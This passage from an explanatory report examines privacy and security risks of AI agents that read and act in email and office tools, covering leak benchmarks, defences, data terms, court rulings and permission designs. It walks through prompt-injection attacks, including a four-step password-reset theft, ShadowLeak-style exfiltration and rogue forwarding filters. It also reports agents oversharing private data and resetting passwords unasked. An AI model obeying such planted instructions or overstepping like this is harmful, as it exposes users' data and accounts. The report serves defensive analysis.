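Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, AgentCIScope, in which agents use tools in simulated versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and WhatsApp. They tested 12 combinations of model and agent framework (the program around the model) on 936 tasks. A task counts as a leak if at least one protected item reaches a destination that the task's rules forbid.

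Every protected item had to belong to a fixed list of 39 kinds of information. A model then judged whether disclosing the item was inappropriate from three points of view, ranging from very protective of privacy to fairly relaxed about it. The researchers kept the item only if the answer was yes for all three. The model also checked each rule against the text of a privacy law or policy.

In a single run, the share of tasks in which private information leaked ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. Both completed at least 97% of the tasks. Opus 5 leaked more often, in 43.6% of tasks, when it ran on the OpenClaw framework.

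Guo and colleagues repeated every task five times and counted how many tasks leaked at least once. This raised the leak rates by 4 to 19 percentage points, with the largest rise for Claude Sonnet 5, from 49.4% to 68.7%. A firm that tests a recurring task once and sees no leak may therefore still have one later. Some tasks must be much more prone to leaks than others. If Opus 5 in Claude Code had the same 32.5% chance of leaking on every task, about 86% of tasks would have leaked at least once in five runs, but only 46.0% did. Repeated testing should therefore find many of the leak-prone tasks.

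Agents protected the most recognisable secrets best. Averaged across the 12 agents, they leaked these shares of the protected items:

| Kind of information | Share leaked |
|---|---|
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| US Social Security numbers | 29.4% |
| Credit card information | 17.1% |

A hotel booking is harder to recognize as private than a card number, because it is sensitive only when certain people see it. Agents were also relatively careful with medical conditions and treatment history, so a newer agent might well have left the driver's hospital stay out of the reply to Harlow. It would be less likely to withhold a colleague's holiday plans.

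In one of the researchers' examples, a recruiting coordinator asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager on the candidates. The agent found a note that one applicant had disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017 and included it in the email. The hiring manager was entitled to know where each candidate stood but not to see background checks. The coordinator had asked for a "complete and precise" email that kept the source's wording, which is an ordinary request.

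#### What the rates can tell a user

Both tests deliberately select difficult cases. Goel and Gurevych generated scenarios with a search that favoured those in which trial agents finished the job and overshared. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenClaw, had already leaked. Many ordinary email requests have nothing private nearby, so 67.9% is not the chance that an agent's next message will leak. Goel and Gurevych recommend using their rates to compare agents.

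People can also disagree about what counts as private. Guo and colleagues had a person review 157 protected items, and the reviewer agreed with 94.3% of them. In one disagreement, the reviewer thought that telling hotel staff about a guest's preferences could help them look after the guest.

Staab and colleagues' own test, PrivacyBench, is closer to office work in one respect, because its 986 sequences each contain four to eight related tasks, with new mail and calendar entries arriving in between. Each private fact has a list of people who may know it, and telling anyone else counts as a leak. Agents without special protection leaked on 10.5% to 31.9% of tasks, depending on the model. These tasks also contain added traps, so the rates may still be higher than in ordinary use.

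Leaks add up over a sequence, and between 47% and 87% of sequences contained at least one. Between 85.6% and 92.3% of the leaks happened on tasks where the agent also did what the user asked, so a user who checks only whether the task was done would miss most of them.

### Making agents more careful

A general instruction to protect privacy does little to prevent leaks. When Staab and colleagues gave three models such an instruction, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell.

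Goel and Gurevych got much better results with more specific instructions. In one version, the agent had to name the recipient and say what was appropriate for that person to know before it wrote anything. Across three models, this cut leakage on attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents also included the required information more often. The two sets of tasks differ, which may explain part of the gap. But a question about who will read the message is easier to act on than a reminder that privacy matters, and users can add it to their own standing instructions.

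Goel and Gurevych also tested a separate model that removed private material from finished drafts without knowing the task. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages that included all the required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. A filter cannot identify which private details are necessary without knowing the purpose of the message.

#### PrivacyFlow

Staab and colleagues' remedy, PrivacyFlow, makes an agent plan its disclosures before it acts:

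1. Rate how sensitive the requested information is, and look for facts about to cross from one setting to another, such as from family mail to a public post.
2. Draft a plan that records whom each fact concerns, where it came from and why somebody collected it.
3. Work out what each recipient could infer by combining the message with what they already know.
4. Compare each flow with the norms of the setting where the fact originated.
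5. Approve the plan, revise it to leave out or blur some details, block it, or ask the user.

A separate agent then carries out the approved plan. For Harlow, a good plan would be to explain that only one van went out and that the firm will credit the second charge, without mentioning the driver.

PrivacyFlow reduced the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80% across six models. The agents also became less useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average score for doing the job fell from 0.97 to 0.94, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.90 to 0.72. Most of Gemini's new failures were incomplete actions, often messages that lacked something the recipient needed. Runtime nearly quadrupled.

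Some models left many decisions to the user. GPT-5.4 asked for one on 89.4% of tasks, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model played the user in these tests and accepted most plans with little resistance, so the results don't show whether a real person would read the questions carefully. PrivacyFlow also doesn't stop the agent that carries out the plan from departing from it.

#### A check at the moment of sending

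*Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026) describes a program that intercepts an agent's draft email before it is sent. The program uses the user's request and the draft to build rules for what the email must keep, what it should state less precisely and what must not be added. A small model running locally rewrites the draft to follow the rules, and a second model checks the result. The program sends only the exact text that passed, and blocks the email if three rounds of rewriting fail.

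On 149 email tasks, local rewriting reduced leakage from 17 emails (11.41%) to 6 (4.03%). The baseline system already had a checker that sent rejected drafts back to the original model for repair, so this reduction is what local rewriting adds to an existing defence. When requests pressed for exact figures or raw records, leakage fell from 28.19% to 18.79%, a cut of about a third, compared with about two thirds for ordinary requests.

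Cai and colleagues rated 92.6% of the rewritten emails as usable, up from 85.2%, although slightly fewer fully satisfied the request. The new method also used fewer tokens from the paid remote models because a local model did the repairs. Models from the same family checked the drafts and later judged whether the emails leaked, so the results would not show a kind of disclosure that both the checker and the judge miss. The researchers spot-checked the judgments but did not run a formal human evaluation.

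### What happens to mail after the agent has read it

Even if the reply to Harlow leaves out the hospital stay, the company that runs the assistant has already received that information. The assistant's terms determine who else may receive it.

Anthropic stores what Claude retrieves from Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar on its own servers with the chat. Deleting the chat deletes that data. Anthropic does not train its models on data from these connectors, but if people on consumer plans have allowed training on their chats, it may use text they paste from their mail and any of Claude's responses that include specific information from the connectors. Claude's summary of Harlow's email might therefore be used for training, although the email itself would not be.

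According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, OpenAI does not by default train on data from its Business, Enterprise and Edu customers. On personal plans, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting controls whether OpenAI may train on eligible conversations. Some connected sources have extra restrictions that can exclude their data from training, so the treatment of data may differ between two apps in the same account.

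ChatGPT can also save information from a connected app as a memory, though not from every source or for every kind of request. When it later calls another app, it may share relevant memories with that app. A memory may record a fact without the circumstances in which someone disclosed it. "The driver is recovering from surgery" could then reappear in a conversation about hiring, with nothing to show that the driver had told only a few colleagues.

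Web searches can also disclose private information in ways users may not expect. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use information from the conversation to write a search query, when search is available and the source permits it. If the manager has just read about the driver's operation and asks how long people usually take to return to work, ChatGPT might search for that operation by name. The operation's name alone would not identify the driver, but a query that also included the firm's name or the town could. An attacker has to trick an agent into putting private text in a web request, but here the agent would do so as part of the normal service.

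An employer may be able to see what its staff ask ChatGPT. In eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, authorised administrators can obtain records of conversations and app activity, which can include the request sent to an app and related response information. An employee who asks ChatGPT to find messages about their own sick leave may leave a record that the IT department can read. Administrators of ordinary Business workspaces don't automatically get access to members' private conversations.

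### Copilot and mail labelled confidential

Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can label a message "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that restricts what software may do with sensitive material. Together, the label and the policy are supposed to stop the Copilot assistant from accessing the message.

In early 2026 this protection failed. Microsoft acknowledged in notice CW1226324 that Copilot Chat was "incorrectly" processing messages with a confidential label, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reported that the fault affected users' Drafts and Sent Items folders and that Microsoft first detected it on 21 January. HotHardware's *Microsoft Blames Bug For Copilot Exposing Confidential Emails In Summaries* reported that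 Microsoft blamed "a code issue" and began to release a fix in early February.

Microsoft later said that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. The health service in England, which had posted the notice for its staff, told BBC News that patient information had not been exposed and that processed emails stayed with their creators, according to a report carried by GMX. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) states that the fault led to privacy breaches, but an AI system wrote that summary, and it does not identify anyone whose mail reached another person.

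Microsoft's statement is probably right about access, since Copilot was summarising people's own drafts and sent mail back to them. But the organisation had used the label to restrict what software could do with the message, and the restriction failed. A summary might also lack the original's label, and its reader could paste it into a report without realising where it came from. Administrators had no obvious reason to suspect a problem, because their labels and policies were set up correctly.

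### Messages between lawyers and clients

Legal advice is among the mail people most want to protect. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally lets a client keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of evidence, but a client who shares them with an outsider can lose that protection.

In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), Judge Rakoff ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged. Bradley Heppner, a former executive accused of fraud, had used Claude to work through possible defences after learning that he was under investigation. His lawyers had not told him to. The FBI later seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

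Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner had not used it at his lawyers' direction. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose data to third parties. Heppner's lawyers argued that some of what he typed had come from them. Rakoff answered that even if that information was privileged, Heppner gave up the protection by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

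This last point is the most worrying for anyone with a connected mailbox. Suppose the workshop equipment firm's lawyer has emailed the accounts manager advice about a dispute with Harlow. If the manager asks the agent to summarise everything about Harlow, it may retrieve that advice and send it to the company that runs the model. Harlow's lawyers could then cite *Heppner* and argue that the firm had shared the advice with an outsider.

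The firm could reasonably reply that its email already sits on Google's or Microsoft's servers, and that lawyers use such services every day without assuming that they lose privilege. Rakoff rejected a comparison with online word processors because using one does not make a document privileged. But that doesn't explain why an email that is already privileged should lose its privilege when it passes through software.

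Other courts have been more cautious. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held that a plaintiff who used ChatGPT without a lawyer kept protection for her litigation material because AI systems are "tools, not persons", according to The Legal 500's *The Risk Radar* (2026). Two more courts declined to rule that using a public chatbot automatically ends legal protection.

These decisions give only limited reassurance that a lawyer's emails would be protected. Most of the rulings that protected AI-assisted material involved people representing themselves or a state rule that expressly covers a party's own work, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026). They also concerned work product (material prepared for litigation), which has separate rules from privilege. Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* explains that the work-product rule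 in federal civil cases covers what a party prepares, while criminal courts have concentrated on protecting lawyers' thinking.

A firm may have a stronger claim to privilege if it uses a business account. Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* notes that *Heppner* concerned a consumer service and that the court did not rule on closed company systems. Gunderson Dettmer, a law firm, advises that limits on training, storage and human review can support a claim of confidentiality but do not create privilege by themselves. A lawyer's instruction to use the tool might also help, since Rakoff left open the possibility that Claude would then count as the lawyer's agent.

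Clients can put legal advice at risk without their lawyers knowing. In *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, a note prompted by ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages, the law firm Holland & Hart suggests that lawyers avoid text messages for highly sensitive matters and talk to clients about who or what can read their accounts.

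## Why some actions are treated as more dangerous than others

Most assistants ask for approval only before actions that write, send or delete. This is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't reflect the risk of several actions that are common in an office mailbox. For example, if the accounts manager's agent reads a lawyer's advice while looking for messages about Harlow, it may weaken the firm's claim to keep that advice confidential, even though it hasn't changed or sent anything.

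### Five properties of a risky action

How dangerous an action is depends mostly on whether someone can undo it, who sees the result, whose authority it carries, whether an outsider could have prompted it, and whether it starts further actions.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an agent's action. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Putting a message in the wrong folder meets all three. An email to an outsider fails the last one, so Waghmare and Sufi class it as irreversible even if the sender can later delete the stored message.

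*Revisable by Design* (2026) takes a milder view of sent email, listing it among the actions that can be made up for later, in this case with a correction. Which view is right depends on the mistake, since a correction can fix a wrong delivery date but can't undo the disclosure of another customer's prices.

The audience matters partly because asking a colleague to ignore a wrong figure is easier than asking a customer. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose agent, almost all of those who let it retrieve files freely wanted to confirm emails before it sent them. Their trust depended mainly on whether a task was irreversible and whether outsiders would see the result. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) puts an unsent draft in a lower risk tier than an email to an outside recipient. It rates each tool call by its specific details, since the same tool can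 read one file or export thousands.

An action also carries the authority of the account that performs it. Harlow would believe a promise of credit because it came from the manager's address, and a computer system carries out an administrator's commands without requiring a reason. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes and places changes to permissions above transfers of money. An administrator can often reverse a permission change in seconds, but whoever gains the new access can use it for many other actions before anybody notices.

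Whether an outsider could have prompted an action depends on what the agent read beforehand. If the manager dictates an email in a new conversation, the recipient and wording come from the manager. If the agent has just read twenty messages from strangers, any of them may have supplied the recipient or wording. According to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026), whether a tool that searches email is safe or dangerous similarly depends on what other tools the agent has.

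Some actions start others that the agent does not control. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer does not undo what the supplier has already done. An action that is acceptable by itself can also complete something the user has forbidden, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). For example, a manager who has ruled out giving Harlow the full price list might approve copying it into a folder, and the next day approve sharing that folder with Harlow.

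### How products and standards rank actions

OpenAI says a ChatGPT action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Its examples include sending a message or invitation, creating or deleting a record, changing sharing settings, making a purchase and sharing health or financial details. These criteria at least partly cover three of the five properties. They don't include whether an outsider could have prompted the action, though OpenAI also applies separate safety checks.

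ChatGPT's permission levels apply this idea in steps. "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read without asking but requires approval for changes. "Allow low-risk actions" also approves minor changes automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. Workplace administrators may instead see the names "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask", according to OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, the Malay edition of its administrator guide. "Important actions" uses nearly the same three criteria, and ChatGPT may block some especially risky actions without giving the user a chance to approve them.

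Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes two groups of Gmail tools in Claude. Read-only tools start as "Always allow", and tools that write or delete start as "Needs approval". The user can change a tool's setting or block the tool. Creating a label and replying to a customer therefore start with the same protection, although a label affects only the user's own mailbox and a reply could commit their company to a payment.

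#### MCP's labels

MCP lets the developer of a connector attach four yes-or-no labels, called hints, to each tool:

| Label | What "yes" means | Assumed if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, instead of only adding things | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
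| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | Yes |

The assistant program can use these labels to decide when to ask for approval. It might run a read-only tool immediately and show a warning before a destructive one.

The word "destructive" is misleading for email. According to Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations implements JsonSerializable*, a reference page for programmers, a tool is not destructive if it only adds things. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a developer could fairly label a sending tool as non-destructive. The same developer might label a tool that moves mail to the trash as destructive, although the user can usually retrieve the message for weeks. An assistant that asked for approval only before destructive actions would then ask before trashing an old newsletter but not before emailing a contract to a stranger. The label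 for outward-facing tools, `openWorldHint`, would flag the email, but only if the assistant takes it into account.

In a random sample from the public MCP registry, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no labels. Developers labelled either every tool on a server or none. By default, an unlabelled tool should count as destructive, but Model Context Protocol acknowledges that assistant programs vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that a label has no effect unless it makes the program ask the user for confirmation. A dishonest connector can also label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

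Waghmare and Sufi measured how much detail the labels lose. They rated 536 tools on their own five-level scale, from actions that change nothing to those that nobody can undo. For the 481 tools with labels they could compare, a ranking based only on the labels differed from theirs in 118 cases. The label-based rating was lower in 33 of these, and 20 tools would have run without an approval that the researchers' ratings required.

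Their ratings are not a reliable standard either. When Sufi reviewed a selection with AI help, the new ratings matched the originals for 75 of 148 tools and were higher for 67. Part of the disagreement was over whether to count the notifications a change sends out and who would be able to reverse the change. A firm that writes its own list of risky actions will probably face the same questions.

#### OWASP on excessive agency

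OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks faults in AI systems rather than individual actions. One of these faults is "excessive agency", which OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces to three causes: tools the job does not need, permissions broader than it needs, and too little human checking of important actions.

OWASP gives the example of an assistant meant only to summarise a person's incoming mail, but which uses a plugin that can also send messages. A hostile email makes it search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The developer can guard against this by using a plugin without a sending tool, signing in with a token that permits only reading, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message. The first two remedies stop the agent from sending, but all three leave it able to read the whole mailbox.

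Excessive agency, which means giving an AI agent too much power, rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list of risks to AI applications to third in 2026. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that practitioners' votes made up 75% of the score and data from 6,639 recorded incidents made up the other 25%. In OWASP (2026), Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury called excessive agency the risk on which the votes and incident data agreed most clearly. Prompt injection stayed first and disclosure of sensitive information second. The list covers AI applications generally, so it can't settle how an office should treat a particular mailbox action.

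### Why Google puts reading above sending

Google sorts the Gmail scopes listed earlier into three tiers. Editing labels is "non-sensitive" and sending mail is "sensitive". Reading mail, managing drafts and changing filters are in the highest tier, "restricted". Even the scope that shows only labels and message headers is restricted. This is nearly the reverse of Claude's defaults, which let the agent read freely but require it to ask before sending.

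The tiers determine what checks a developer must pass before asking the public for access. A developer who wants a restricted scope must show that the app needs it. If the data passes through a server, an assessor approved by Google must also examine the app's security at least every 12 months, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*. An assistant's approval levels apply later, when a user has connected the account and the agent is about to act.

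Google's ranking measures exposure, meaning how much private information an app can obtain. A thief who breaks into a company that holds tokens for reading mail could copy years of its customers' correspondence. If the tokens permit only sending, the thief can't open any of the old messages. The rankings used by OpenAI, Anthropic and MCP mostly measure consequences, meaning what the agent's action changes in the world. Both are useful, but they can give opposite answers about the same mailbox:

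| Ranking | What it sorts | Reading mail | Sending mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Actions, by outside effect, exposure of sensitive information and difficulty of undoing | No prompt except under "Always ask" | May need review |
| Claude's defaults | Tools, by whether they only read | Runs without a prompt | Needs approval |
| MCP | Tools, by four labels | Read-only | Can count as non-destructive, but faces outward |
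| OWASP | Faults in a system's design | Appropriate for an assistant that summarises mail | An unnecessary power for the same assistant |
| Google | Scopes, by access to private data | Restricted, the highest tier | Sensitive, the middle tier |

#### Where ranking by exposure goes wrong

A connector with only Gmail's sending scope could still email Harlow false bank details, yet Google ranks that scope as less sensitive than the one for reading message headers. For the customer who then pays the wrong account, sending is the more dangerous permission.

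The tiers also make it harder to build an app that saves drafts for a person to check. Such an app needs a restricted scope, while an app that sends immediately needs only a sensitive scope. An assistant that also reads the inbox needs a restricted scope anyway, but the developer of a tool that only writes reminders has a reason to skip the draft.

Google's assessment concerns how securely a developer handles data. A company could protect its servers well and still offer an agent that obeys instructions in hostile email. Google also exempts apps used only by an organisation's own staff, so an assistant that a firm builds for itself may never go through the assessment.

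#### Where ranking by consequences goes wrong

Ranking actions by their consequences puts almost all reading at the bottom, even though reading is how hostile instructions and private data enter the model's input. It also underrates the web requests that leaked data in the ShadowLeak attack, because opening a web page looks like reading.

Waghmare and Sufi used 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public benchmarks to work out when different approval rules would have paused the agent. In 29 successful attacks, they could identify the action that did the harm. A rule that required approval for everything except reading would have paused 18 of those actions. Another rule applied once the agent had read any data during the session. From then on, it required approval for every call that could send data out, unless an administrator had approved the destination. This rule would have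 paused all 29.

All 11 extra cases depended on counting a web page visit as a possible way for data to leave. The stricter rule produced 1,904 approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule. These figures were calculated from old recordings, with no user present to approve or refuse requests, so they don't show how many attacks a real user would have stopped. They suggest that a rule can take into account what the agent has already read without adding many approval requests.

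A possible remedy is to classify the type of action and the sensitivity of the data separately instead of combining them in one scale. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes permission rules that do this. A user can then require approval for looking up a bank record, which is a reading action that involves financial information, without requiring it for every search. However, five of the study's actions fitted none of the categories and ran automatically.

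### Nine actions in the accounts manager's mailbox and help desk

The ratings below are this report's own, based on applying the five properties to the workshop equipment firm, and no published standard assigns them. They assume that the assistant uses the manager's accounts and has already read mail from strangers, so an outsider could in principle have prompted any of the nine actions. The fifth column describes how an outsider might influence or use each one.

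| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who sees the result? | Whose authority does it carry? | What could an outsider do with it? | Does it start anything else? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a thread | Nothing to undo | The manager | The manager's right to read | Distort the summary through text in the thread | Only if the manager acts on a false summary | Low |
| Read a login code | No, though the code soon expires | The manager, and anyone the agent passes it to | The manager's, on another service | Request the code, then try to obtain it | It can open another account | High |
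| Label a message | Yes | The manager | The manager's, within the mailbox | Make a message harder to find | Rarely | Low |
| Save a draft | Yes | The manager | None until somebody sends it | Insert a false claim for the manager to overlook | Only if somebody sends it | Low |
| Send to a colleague | Rarely | The colleague, and anyone they forward it to | The manager's, inside the firm | Get a false request past a colleague's suspicion | The colleague may issue a credit | Medium |
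| Send to a new outside address | No | Someone the firm may not know | The firm's | Supply the address and receive private data | The recipient may pay or rely on it | High |
| Open an internal ticket | Partly, since staff may already have seen it | Support staff | The manager's, inside the firm | Make an outside request look internal | It may start automated work | Medium |
| Reply publicly on a ticket | No, once the help desk emails it | The customer and anyone copied in | The firm's | Ask for private data and receive it in the reply | The customer may act on it | High |
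| Create a forwarding filter | The filter can be deleted, but the forwarded copies remain | Whoever reads the other mailbox | The manager's | Receive future mail | Yes, each time a message matches | High |

Sending an email is rated as more dangerous than saving the same text as a draft because only sending it reaches another person. Emailing a new outside address is rated as more dangerous than emailing a colleague, a distinction the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also makes when it advises explicit approval for external emails. Internal emails can still reach outsiders, though, because a group address that looks internal may include a contractor, and a colleague can forward any message.

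A public reply on a ticket deserves the same caution as an email to a stranger, because the help desk sends it to whoever filed the ticket. Some products might still describe it to the manager as "add comment".

Claude's two default groups would suit most outgoing actions, since each would need approval. But in Gmail, Claude would ask the manager before adding a label and would not ask before reading a message that contains a login code. Asking about the code instead of the label would probably interrupt people less often and protect them better.

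### Password resets and login codes

Rishi Bhargava of Descope told Tom's Guide that agents are low-risk when they research products, because they only gather information. Reading a mailbox also gathers information, but he put email first among the things people should be careful about handing over. Unlike a product page, an email can give its reader access to other accounts.

Most websites let users who have forgotten a password request a reset link by email. The website assumes that whoever can read the mailbox owns the account. An attacker could exploit this through an agent in four steps:

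1. The attacker enters the manager's email address on the reset page of a supplier's website.
2. The website emails a reset link to the manager.
3. A planted instruction causes the agent to find the message and pass the link to the attacker.
4. The attacker opens the link, chooses a new password and can now place orders in the firm's name.

The agent in this example only has to read a message and find a way to send out a short piece of text. An agent that controls a browser could use the link on its own, so the attacker would not need to receive anything. An agent could also reset a password without an attacker being involved. Bhargava says people in the industry are already seeing agents reset passwords and take other steps their users did not expect. If the manager asks an agent to download a receipt and the saved password doesn't work, requesting a new one is an obvious way to finish the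 job.

Login codes often expire within minutes, which makes them harder to steal. But the attacker decides when to request one, and an agent that runs whenever mail arrives may read it within seconds. If a website sends both its reset links and its login codes by email, two checks that are supposed to be separate depend on the same mailbox. A website that also requires a code from an app on the manager's phone, or a passkey stored there, would still keep the attacker out.

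An agent with permission to read mail can read password reset links as well as newsletters. Gmail's headers-only scope keeps the agent from seeing links in the message text, but it still includes subject lines, where services often put login codes. This is a good argument for Google's decision to restrict even that scope.

People's sense of risk may not help them much in judging whether an agent should read password reset emails. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether an action could be undone and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. Reading a reset email leaves nothing in the mailbox to undo, and the only visible trace may be that the message is no longer marked as unread.

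### Forwarding filters

A mail filter is a standing rule that the mail service applies to each new message. It can label, archive or delete the message, or forward a copy to another address. Creating a filter looks about as serious as adding a label, because it takes one small action and the manager can delete the filter in a few seconds.

Creating a mail filter is much more serious if the filter forwards messages. If fifteen customer emails a week match it, one approval results in about 780 forwarded messages in a year. Deleting the filter stops further forwarding but can't recall messages already sent. Because the mail service does the forwarding, it continues even when the agent isn't running, and a later check of the agent's outgoing mail would find none of these messages.

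MCP's labels would handle this poorly. A developer might label the tool non-destructive, because a new filter only adds a rule, and treat the mailbox settings as a closed system. Waghmare and Sufi's method for converting labels into ratings would then place the tool in their second-lowest class, where their software adds no approval request. By their definition it belongs in the highest class, because the filter delivers private mail to an outsider.

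Gmail partly protects against this by forwarding only to addresses that the account has already verified. An ordinary connector can't add a new address, because only administrators' software can get the scope for that, so an agent using a connector could misuse only an address already on the list. An agent in a signed-in browser could try to add one on Gmail's settings page. Gmail would send a confirmation message to the new address, which an attacker could answer, but Gmail may also ask the user to prove their identity. Gmail then shows a notice about the forwarding for about a week, after which the manager would have to check the settings to discover the forwarding. Microsoft's business mail service blocks automatic forwarding to outside addresses by default, but administrators can allow it.

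Claude can create filters in Gmail, but Anthropic does not specify in its directory whether those filters can forward mail. A prompt asking the user to approve a filter is useful only if it shows what the filter does with messages and, if it forwards them, where they go.

A filter can also do harm without forwarding anything. Criminals who take over mailboxes commonly add rules that hide replies. If a hostile email has led the agent to send Harlow new bank details, a filter that archives everything from Harlow would keep the manager from seeing a reply asking whether the change is genuine. The filter exposes no private data to outsiders, and the manager can restore the archived mail, but Harlow could pay before the manager finds it.

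## Limits on access and how well they work

The workshop equipment firm can restrict its agent at several points, from the token a service issues to the moment data leaves the company's network. Ordinary code enforces some of these limits the same way every time, while others depend on a person or a model judging correctly.

### Narrower grants

An agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. A read-only token, or an Exchange rule that restricts a program to certain mailboxes, still limits the agent even if the model follows every instruction an attacker writes.

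Limiting an agent's access doesn't prevent misuse of the access it still has. In the ShadowLeak attack, the agent could leak data without sending email because it could read the inbox and open a web address. Limits also reduce what the agent can do for the user. For example, an assistant that can't send email can't chase overdue invoices overnight. Users often can't choose a narrower grant. ChatGPT, for instance, requests the same Gmail scope from everyone.

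A program can also narrow the agent's tools for each task. Progent, a research system, has a language model read the user's request and write rules for which tools the agent may use and what inputs it may give them. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, tested Progent on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office, chat, banking and travel software. It includes 629 test cases in which the material the agent reads contains an attack. With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 11.5%. When no attack was present, the agent completed 78.2% of the tasks with Progent and 82.7% without it.

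Progent did far worse on AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent finds out what to do as it goes along. In the results published with the benchmark, based on the older GPT-4o, task completion fell from 53.3% to 6.7%. Rules based on the request probably can't allow for what the agent will discover. For example, the request "Deal with Harlow's complaint" doesn't mention the warehouse chat, where the answer was.

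### Approved-recipient lists

Business administrators can limit how ChatGPT uses email by setting fixed rules about the details of a tool call, which OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) calls parameter constraints. One rule might allow email only to addresses at the company's own domain. Another might let the agent search only for messages from approved senders, which keeps strangers' text away from the model. ChatGPT can take a rule into account before it acts and explain to the user why a request won't work.

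A list of approved recipients stops the agent from emailing the customer list to an unknown address, even if it follows an injected instruction. It doesn't check what an email contains, so the agent could still send an approved customer another customer's prices or a false promise of credit. It also doesn't cover replies that the help desk sends, unless an administrator restricts those too. Approving a whole domain can be too broad. If the firm approves gmail.com because a few customers use Gmail, anyone can open a free account and become an approved recipient.

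A strict list of approved contacts blocks legitimate new ones. In a small banking test, *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that a strict list of approved payees cut completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate first payment. The list did not reduce the number of successful attacks, since the two models in the test had already resisted them all. A sales team that hears from new customers every day would run into this problem constantly.

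The firm could ask a person to approve messages to unfamiliar recipients instead of blocking them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared the two approaches on AgentDojo, using a different set of restrictions. Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated user could approve some of them. In practice, the gain depends on users reading the requests.

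### Approval prompts

A person who reads a draft carefully can catch problems that a list of allowed recipients can't, such as a credit the firm doesn't owe, but the evidence suggests that people often don't read carefully.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

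The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. A technical command is harder to judge than an email in plain English, and the accounts manager might do better judging a reply to a familiar customer. But the decline over a long session seems likely to happen with email too, because it comes from repetition.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole jobs, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users will have rejected a plan only because they preferred a different approach. Still, the manager would probably pay more attention to one list of overdue customers with the proposed wording than to forty separate emails.

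Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that handle files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

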